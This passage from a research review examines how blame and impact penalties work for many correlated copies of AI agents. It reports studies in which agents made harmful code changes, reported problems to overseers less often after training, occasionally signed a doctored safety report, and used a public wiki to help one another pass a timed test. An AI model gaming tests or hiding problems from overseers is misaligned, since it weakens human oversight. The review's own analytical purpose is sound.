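The fourth row shows how the effect arises. The service fails on every busy day (t = 0.9) and on no quiet day (t = 0.3). The probability that the day is busy is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% if a copy sends and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5% if it doesn't. The difference is 62.5 percentage points, or 625,000 units of expected damage, although the copy's own request practically never affects whether the service fails.

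Correlation alone doesn't make a copy's influence vanish. In the second and third rows, a copy penalized for its expected effect would still hold back, because that effect (500 and 125, respectively) exceeds its gain of 5. The penalty fails when the shared tendency jumps over the threshold without landing near it, as in the last two rows.

Very little correlation is enough to make the formula for independent copies useless. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, start from a standard result about averages. If each agent's behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents is ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

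(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but does not change ρσ². For 10,000 copies, the two terms are equal when ρ is about 0.0001. At the table's correlation of 0.014, the standard deviation of the total is about 580 requests, compared with 49 for independent copies. A test with a few hundred pairs of runs would probably miss a correlation that small.

### Two readings of "if this copy did nothing"

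Correlated copies reveal an ambiguity in every counterfactual impact measure. Asking what would happen if a copy did nothing can mean intervening to block this one request while leaving the other copies as they are. The marginal effect and the influence both use this meaning. The question can also mean conditioning, or asking what the world is probably like given that this copy sent nothing. The effect uses this second meaning, which also treats the copy's inaction as evidence about the other copies.

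Isaacs and colleagues illustrate the gap in a footnote with a case they call Newcomb's Chicken, after a well-known puzzle about a predicted choice. An extremely reliable predictor studies a shopper's social media history. If it expects the shopper to buy a chicken, it produces two chickens, and otherwise it produces one. A shopper who buys can expect two chickens to exist, while a shopper who doesn't can expect only one. But the predictor has already produced the chickens by the time the shopper chooses, so buying doesn't affect how many there are.

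Their uncertainty argument assumes that the way production would respond to purchases is independent of how many purchases people actually make. Newcomb's Chicken violates this assumption because both depend on the shopper's character. Copies acting in lockstep are in a similar situation. The weights and the prompt have already determined what the other 9,999 will do, so one copy's choice reveals their behaviour without changing it.

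Armstrong and Levinstein define impact with probabilities conditional on whether the start-up signal gets through the unstable gas. If each copy has its own signal, learning that one is blocked gives no information about the others. R is therefore 0 in lockstep, as it is for an intervention, even though the definition resembles the conditioning reading. They use conditional probability for simplicity, and note that someone interested only in an AI's causal consequences, not its evidential impact, might prefer a counterfactual comparison.

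If the copy's own choice replaces the signal, and the only variable is whether the service is up, R becomes the size of the copy's effect. With busy and quiet days, R rises from practically 0 to 0.625, and in lockstep it rises from 0 to 1. If μ is set at the full damage, a copy loses hundreds of thousands of units by sending, so it holds back, as do copies that calculate the same way. In lockstep, either all the copies send or none do, and holding back is better because they lose 950,000 units overall if they all send.

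Conditioning on the choice fails when a copy is certain to send, because it then assigns probability 0 to not sending. The gas solved that problem, but it did so by making the condition uninformative. The charge also depends on what the copy already knows. Once the copy learns that the day is busy, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the others, and R falls back to almost 0.

A copy can also have a large effect without causing anything. Häggström and colleagues describe a voter who always backs the favourite in the polls and so has a large effect, even without any real influence on the result. A copy that merely wrote a log entry whenever traffic was heavy would likewise have an effect close to 1. Effects can also be negative, as for a committee member who antagonises the others. A copy that sent requests only on quiet days would have a negative effect, and because R does not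 depend on the sign, the copy would be penalised for its caution.

How much one copy's choice reveals about the others' depends on why they act alike. If they reason in the same way from the same prompt, a reason for one to hold back is a reason for all of them. But if many copies are acting because many users want something from the service, one copy's refusal doesn't reduce the other users' demand. A designer could separate these two causes by holding each user's request fixed and treating only the copy's response to it as evidence about the other copies. Another approach is to judge a policy as if every copy adopted it.

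### Four agents and one identifier

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports the closest test of whether copies of one model act independently. Each group consisted of four separate calls to the same model, with no communication between them. Each agent chose whether to participate in a task, and the group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f was the fraction that participated. The prompt also contained an irrelevant identifier, a long random number like those software uses as labels. If each agent participated independently with probability 1/3, the group's average loss would be 0.056.

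When each agent had its own identifier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had losses between 0.041 and 0.051, close to the loss expected from independent choices. When all four agents in a group shared an identifier, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% that independent choices would produce. Losses rose to 0.21 for Sol and 0.19 for Gemini, higher than the 0.111 for a group in which nobody ever participated. If the average participation rate stayed at a third, these losses imply a correlation between two agents of about 0.9 for Sol and 0.8 for Gemini.

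The agents mostly behaved as though they had converted the identifier to a fraction between 0 and 1 and participated if that fraction was below the target. Giving each agent a different identifier therefore let them randomize independently, while a shared identifier correlated their decisions.

The groups were small, but the result should carry over to larger ones because the calls were separate. In tests of single agents, the models that followed this rule gave the same answer to a repeated prompt 78% to 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for independent draws. Agreement would be about 92% if each copy had a 96% chance of giving one of the two answers, with the identifier determining which. Ten thousand copies with the same identifier would then send either about 9,600 requests or about 400, and almost never 5,999.

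However, copies with the same weights and prompt didn't always agree. Without an identifier, 39% of the Sol groups were unanimous, not far above the 33% expected from independent choices at the same rate. Models normally pick their words partly at random, and here that randomness was apparently enough to produce disagreement. Gemini never participated without an identifier. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule less closely, and only 33% of its groups were unanimous when they shared an identifier.

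### What prompts, sampling and context change

When Ezaki and colleagues described the shared number as a record's identifier instead of an agent's, the share of Sol groups that were unanimous fell to 59%, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. They also told each agent to choose at random and independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent choices.

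Supplying the randomness worked much better. In all 768 answers where each agent received a private random number, the three models participated exactly when that number was below 1/3. An operator could make copies of one model close to independent this way, for example by giving each copy its own random number and having it send only if the number is below 0.58.

The numbers must be unrelated as well as different. Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents identifiers created in the same millisecond, which began with the same digits because that format starts with the time. Participation rose to 95% for Sol and 93% for Gemini, and the losses, 0.385 and 0.368, were larger than with a single shared identifier. This failure shifts the average, so a test that looked only for correlation could miss it.

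Making a model's output more random may not make its copies act more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Wu and colleagues which found that a single model's answers to a task, such as the code it writes, vary less than the examples in its training data. Changing the prompts or the sampling settings, including temperature (how randomly the model picks its words), did not fix this.

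Agents can also become correlated by reading one another's work. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents found that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments they ran in, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) modelled three of the agents' decisions: which page to write on, what name to use and how to word the message. Simple models of copying, each with one adjustable number, reproduced how unevenly the agents gathered on pages and how often parts of names recurred. They also reproduced how pages were internally consistent but differed from one another.

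The effect of an intervention also depends on whether copies imitate each other. If a later copy sends a request because it saw an earlier copy send one, blocking the earlier request prevents both. If each request leads to half of another on average, blocking one early request prevents an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 requests. A marginal effect calculated with the other 9,999 copies' actions held fixed would leave out the additional request.

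### Would different models be more independent?

Mixing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim and colleagues tested how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed on 60% of such questions, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another test, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance.

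Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different companies and architectures behind them. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

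Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios, averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Their shared variance, ρσ², was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Single runs would be less correlated, because averaging five answers removes some of the random variation between runs. Having the same provider made no significant difference, unlike in Kim and colleagues' data, but seven models give only 21 pairs.

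They also simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices tracked the true value more closely as the models' share of the market rose. They then gave every model the same commentary, which put the true value 25–30% below what the model's signal indicated. When all the traders were copies of the model, the pricing error was five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. This shows how a common input can make agreement harmful instead of helpful. But because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value, the result doesn't separate the harm done by correlation from the harm of misleading each trader.

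*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions, and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. The paper contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, and subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts is enough to make the errors correlated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities at random would have an error correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

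Mixing models might not help with shared identifiers either. In an exploratory comparison, Ezaki and colleagues found that Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of the tested identifiers, compared with the 53% expected if their choices were independent. They didn't test groups that mixed models. For the public service, even a large reduction would leave the correlation far above 0.0001.

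### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

In *Claude's Constitution*, the statement of intended values that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith list the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions among the considerations for weighing a possible harm. This consideration applies, for instance, when a user asks for information that is already freely available. If a copy applied it to what other copies would do anyway, it could conclude that its own action has no impact, as the copies sending requests did.

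Claude's constitution argues for caution about acting independently, partly because Claude operates at a scale where errors "can compound or be duplicated across conversations". It also asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed in the past. A soldier who refuses to fire on protesters may change nothing if others will fire, and the check works only when enough people refuse. Copies that act alike could all refuse together, which would be enough. But an argument that persuaded one copy to cooperate would probably persuade most of the others.

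## Which attribution rules reduce harm when agents optimise against them?

Copies that act alike will also respond alike to a penalty, so a rule that looks fair for one fixed set of actions may do badly once the copies adapt to it. Researchers have tested a few rules on agents that adapt, but only in groups far smaller than 10,000.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause harm together but little or none alone. For example, one robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow warehouse corridor bothers nobody, but several at once block the way for human workers. Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor, given how harmful every combination of robots is, then calculates the joint penalty. A method called RECON splits this into a separate penalty for each robot, and the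 robots plan again.

In the second round, a robot still puts its task first and uses the penalty only to choose among plans that do the task equally well, or nearly as well if the designer allows some loss. If the designer allows no loss, a copy that gains 5 units from its request would keep sending it however large the penalty. The study therefore tests whether blame can steer robots towards harmless ways of doing the same work, not whether it makes them give up any of that work.

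### A penalty that levels off

If N robots carry large shelves through a corridor, the joint penalty is

β × log(αN + 1)

where β sets the scale and α sets how quickly the penalty rises with the first few robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose a logarithm to model harms that level off, as when an 11th robot joins 10 that already block the corridor. With both constants set to 1, the penalty rises from 2.40 to 2.48, or by less than 4%.

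On this concave curve, the average effect per robot for 10 robots is 0.24 and the marginal effect is 0.095, so the ten marginal effects add up to 40% of the penalty. For 100 robots, they add up to 22%. With these constants, a lone robot would incur a penalty of 0.69, more than a quarter of the penalty for ten, which fits poorly with the premise that one robot acting alone does almost no harm.

### How RECON divides the blame

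RECON compares the actual penalty, R, with the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by itself. It varies only the features that matter for the harm, such as the size of the robot's shelf, and keeps everything else fixed. Write d_i for the difference and R* for the largest joint penalty possible. The robot's score is

b_i = ½ × (R* + ε + d_i)

and its blame is

B_i = R × b_i / (the sum of all the robots' scores)

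The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The difference d_i can be negative, because all of a robot's alternatives may be worse than what it is already doing. Adding R* and halving the result keeps the score between 0 and R*, apart from ε. The second formula makes the blame add up to the joint penalty.

Every score contains the same R*, so when the differences are small compared with R*, the scores are nearly equal and each of n robots gets close to 1/n of the blame. Suppose ten robots share a corridor, five with large shelves and five with small shelves that do no harm. The joint penalty is log 6, or 1.79. Each robot with a large shelf could have lowered it by 0.18, and R* is 2.40. RECON assigns 10.4% of the blame to each robot with a large shelf and 9.6% to each of the others. The harmless robots together get 48% of the blame, whereas they would get none under Shapley shares. Even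 a robot that could have prevented the worst possible penalty gets at most about twice the blame of one that could have changed nothing.

If all 10,000 copies send requests to the public service, every copy's difference d_i is 0 and its blame is 100 units, the same as the average effect, so the blame doesn't vanish. But the formula would also assign 100 units to a copy that held back while the other 9,999 sent, because its difference would be 0 too. Since holding back wouldn't reduce a copy's blame, the blame wouldn't deter it from sending.

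In RECON's basic version, holding back does carry a smaller penalty, because the method records blame only for situations that the robots' original plans reach and sets the penalty to zero everywhere else. But robots with new plans may then do harm in situations that carry no penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore trained a model to predict the blame in new situations, and in one version they added counterfactual situations to its training data. For the public service, that addition could backfire, because if the same formula supplied the blame for those situations, the copies would learn that holding back also carries a penalty of 100.

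### Three simulations and two real robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated three settings, with five layouts of each:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples, and several of them close to a coral can damage it with residue.
- Kitchen robots cook soup while others clean, and food or waste near the bins causes smells and flies.
- Warehouse robots carry shelves through narrow corridors that people also use.

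The simulations compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects and with two other rules. One was a "considerate" reward, which combines a robot's own task reward with a term for the penalty assigned to the other robots. The other was a modified difference reward. RECON subtracts the lowest penalty the robot could have caused from the actual one, but the modified rule's formula, as printed, subtracts the highest, so a robot that chose its most harmful option would score 0. If the simulations used that formula, they are weak evidence about difference rewards as Wolpert and colleagues defined them.

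With 25 robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian varied how many could change their plans, starting with the most blamed. The RECON versions reduced harm without changing every robot's plan. In some cases, some harm remained even when all 25 replanned, because tasks took priority over reducing harm. When they varied the number of robots and let half replan, all the RECON versions had lower penalties than the other rules. With 100 robots, basic RECON took 4 minutes for the underwater setting, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, while the difference reward took 3, 10 and 174.

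They also ran a trial with two real robots making deliveries indoors, on a map where some harm was unavoidable.

| Rule | Share of states that were harmful | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40.3% | 5.4 |
| Modified difference reward | 38.9% | 6.7 |
| Considerate reward | 46.8% | 4.8 |
| RECON, generalised with counterfactual data | 10.3% | 5.3 |

The gap between RECON and the difference reward is about four times the larger of their standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance on this map. The difference reward's small advantage over no mitigation could easily be due to chance. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that the considerate reward did worse than no mitigation because the joint penalty is lower with few robots, which makes each robot less cautious.

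The trial doesn't show how much the blame formula itself contributed, because RECON also had a learned model of new situations and the trial didn't include a difference reward with the same kind of model. The simulations are better evidence, since basic RECON did well there too. The trial also involved little redundancy. A penalty could arise when only one robot was in a harmful place, and with the constants above, the second robot's marginal effect is still 37% of the joint penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian published the work at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025.

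The logarithmic penalty also favours a rule like RECON, because on a concave curve, charges near the average can work when marginal charges are too small. The simulations don't show how RECON would perform with convex harm or a sudden failure.

### Rules that can reward worse behaviour

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared five blame rules by the properties they guarantee. One is the Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every possible subset of the other agents the same weight. Another, max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have prevented.

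| Rule | Total blame never exceeds the loss | Total blame equals the loss | No group gets more blame than the loss it could have prevented | Better behaviour never raises an agent's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | No | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Weaker version | No | Weaker version |

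All five assign no blame to an agent that makes no difference to any group, a property that RECON lacks.

For the public service, a copy's Banzhaf index is the damage multiplied by the probability that the copy is pivotal when each other copy sends with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 6,000 requests, the index is practically 0. With a threshold of 5,000, it is about 8,000 units per copy, and the copies' total blame is about 80 times the damage. Max-efficient rationality assigns 0 to every copy when all 10,000 send, because no single copy could have saved the service.

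Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the property in the last column of the table with two simulated agents that steer the same vehicle across a grid. The second agent can override the first for a small penalty, and it plans using an estimate of how reliably the first one acts. A rule that encourages good performance should give the second agent the least blame when this estimate is correct. The marginal effect and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index didn't. An agent trained to minimise its Shapley blame could therefore learn to act on a wrong estimate of its partner's reliability.

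These rules also assume that an investigator knows how each agent behaves. Applying the Shapley formula to estimates typically assigns some agents too much blame, and the excess grows with the uncertainty. One correction is to assume the best joint behaviour that fits the evidence. This keeps the total blame from exceeding the true loss, but an individual agent may still get too much. A stricter correction is to give each agent the lowest blame that any plausible behaviour would justify. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this Blackstone consistency, after William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

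The strict correction has a drawback: agents that expect too little blame have less reason to behave well. In the experiments, total blame fell as uncertainty grew, and it fell to zero under the marginal effect and max-efficient rationality even when the errors were small. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more in total. The problem could be severe for copies. If an operator can't prove from its logs that any particular copy sent requests, the lowest plausible blame for every copy is 0, even if the operator can prove that at least 6,000 of them did.

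### Shapley credit in training

Shapley credit can also be used to train agents. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) used it to train teams in the strategy game StarCraft II, with one agent per unit. A neural network called the critic estimated how well the team would do. To measure what a set of agents contributed, the method replaced their actions with a default and recorded how much the critic's estimate changed. It sampled five subsets per agent at each step instead of evaluating every subset.

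Most methods won nearly every battle on the easiest maps. The next table shows average win rates on three harder maps. COMA is an older method that credits agents one at a time. QMIX learns to combine the agents' individual values into a team value. QPD averages effects along a path, much as the Aumann–Shapley price does.

| Battle | Shapley credit | QMIX | QPD | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units a side, including one powerful Colossus | 60% | 90% | 72% | 15% |
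| 8 units a side | 90% | 67% | 80% | 3% |
| 8 units against 9 | 20% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first row to the Colossus, which every unit had to learn to attack first, so cooperation could add less. The comparison with COMA doesn't isolate the effect of Shapley credit, because the two methods differ in other ways. A cleaner test removed only the Shapley averaging and credited each agent for its own marginal effect. On the three easiest maps, the averaging improved results on two and gave no advantage on the third, and it made learning steadier. An earlier Shapley method, SQDDPG, won at most 2% of the battles in the table, so the Shapley formula alone doesn't guarantee good results.

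*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the idea to a different problem, dividing credit among one agent's successive actions. The method replays an episode with some actions chosen afresh, keeping the same random events wherever the replay matches the original, so that luck affecting both versions cancels out. In one test, the agent's first choice led either to a task where its final action decided the reward or to a coin toss. With random noise added to the rewards, the Shapley method succeeded more often than all the alternatives, though several matched or beat it without the noise.

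Another test required a long chain of correct steps, with a tempting shortcut at each one. Every method started with one successful example. Only the Shapley method, combined with extra practice on important parts of past episodes, kept working on chains longer than 10 steps. It needed fewer episodes but not less simulation overall, because it ran 16 replays for every episode.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that their redistribution of reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. This holds because the credits for all the actions add up to the episode's result minus the result of a baseline replay, and the same agent collects all of them. The proof doesn't extend to 10,000 copies that each maximise only their own share, because the division of the total then affects what each copy does.

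### Language-model agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a harm penalty on language models in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. They gave pairs of agents separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent sometimes did the other a favour by changing a file, which could break a service that belonged to an absent team. With GPT-6 Luna, an explicit penalty for such harm reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of tasks in which an agent granted a favour also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

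| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Feedback naming the change that did the damage | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, mostly by making favours safer and slightly by making them rarer. Feedback worked about as well without discouraging help. Each condition had 20 runs of ten tasks, and every task had a safe solution.

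Choudhury and colleagues count a favour as harmful if undoing it alone repairs the absent team's service. This marginal test works here because a single change usually causes the damage. It would miss damage that either of two favours would have caused on its own.

A designer can also avoid dividing credit. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents with the same weights by giving every agent the group's total reward. The developers of an earlier system, Kimi K2.5, had trained only the coordinating agent, partly because it was unclear how to credit the others. Zarov and colleagues found that the undivided reward was enough, as the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps.

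The effect on safety was mixed. In tests of oversight, no agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report refused. But agents became less likely to report problems to humans in two of the three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. A shared reward removes the need to divide blame, but it covers only the harms its designer included.

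The largest of these experiments had 100 simulated robots, and the largest with language-model agents had nine. But Zarov and colleagues note that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem.

At that size, even a shared reward could lead training towards the stable state in which every copy sends a request. Suppose 10,000 copies with the same weights each send a request with probability 0.7, and all receive G, the total gains minus the damage, as their reward. The service fails in every run and each extra request adds 5 units to G, so training makes the copies more likely to send. To learn to hold back, they would need some runs in which thousands fewer of them sent requests. Independent choices would almost never produce such a run, but a shared cue could. If the cue led all the copies to hold back in some runs and to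 send in others, the runs without requests would score 950,000 units higher, and training would make the copies more likely to hold back.
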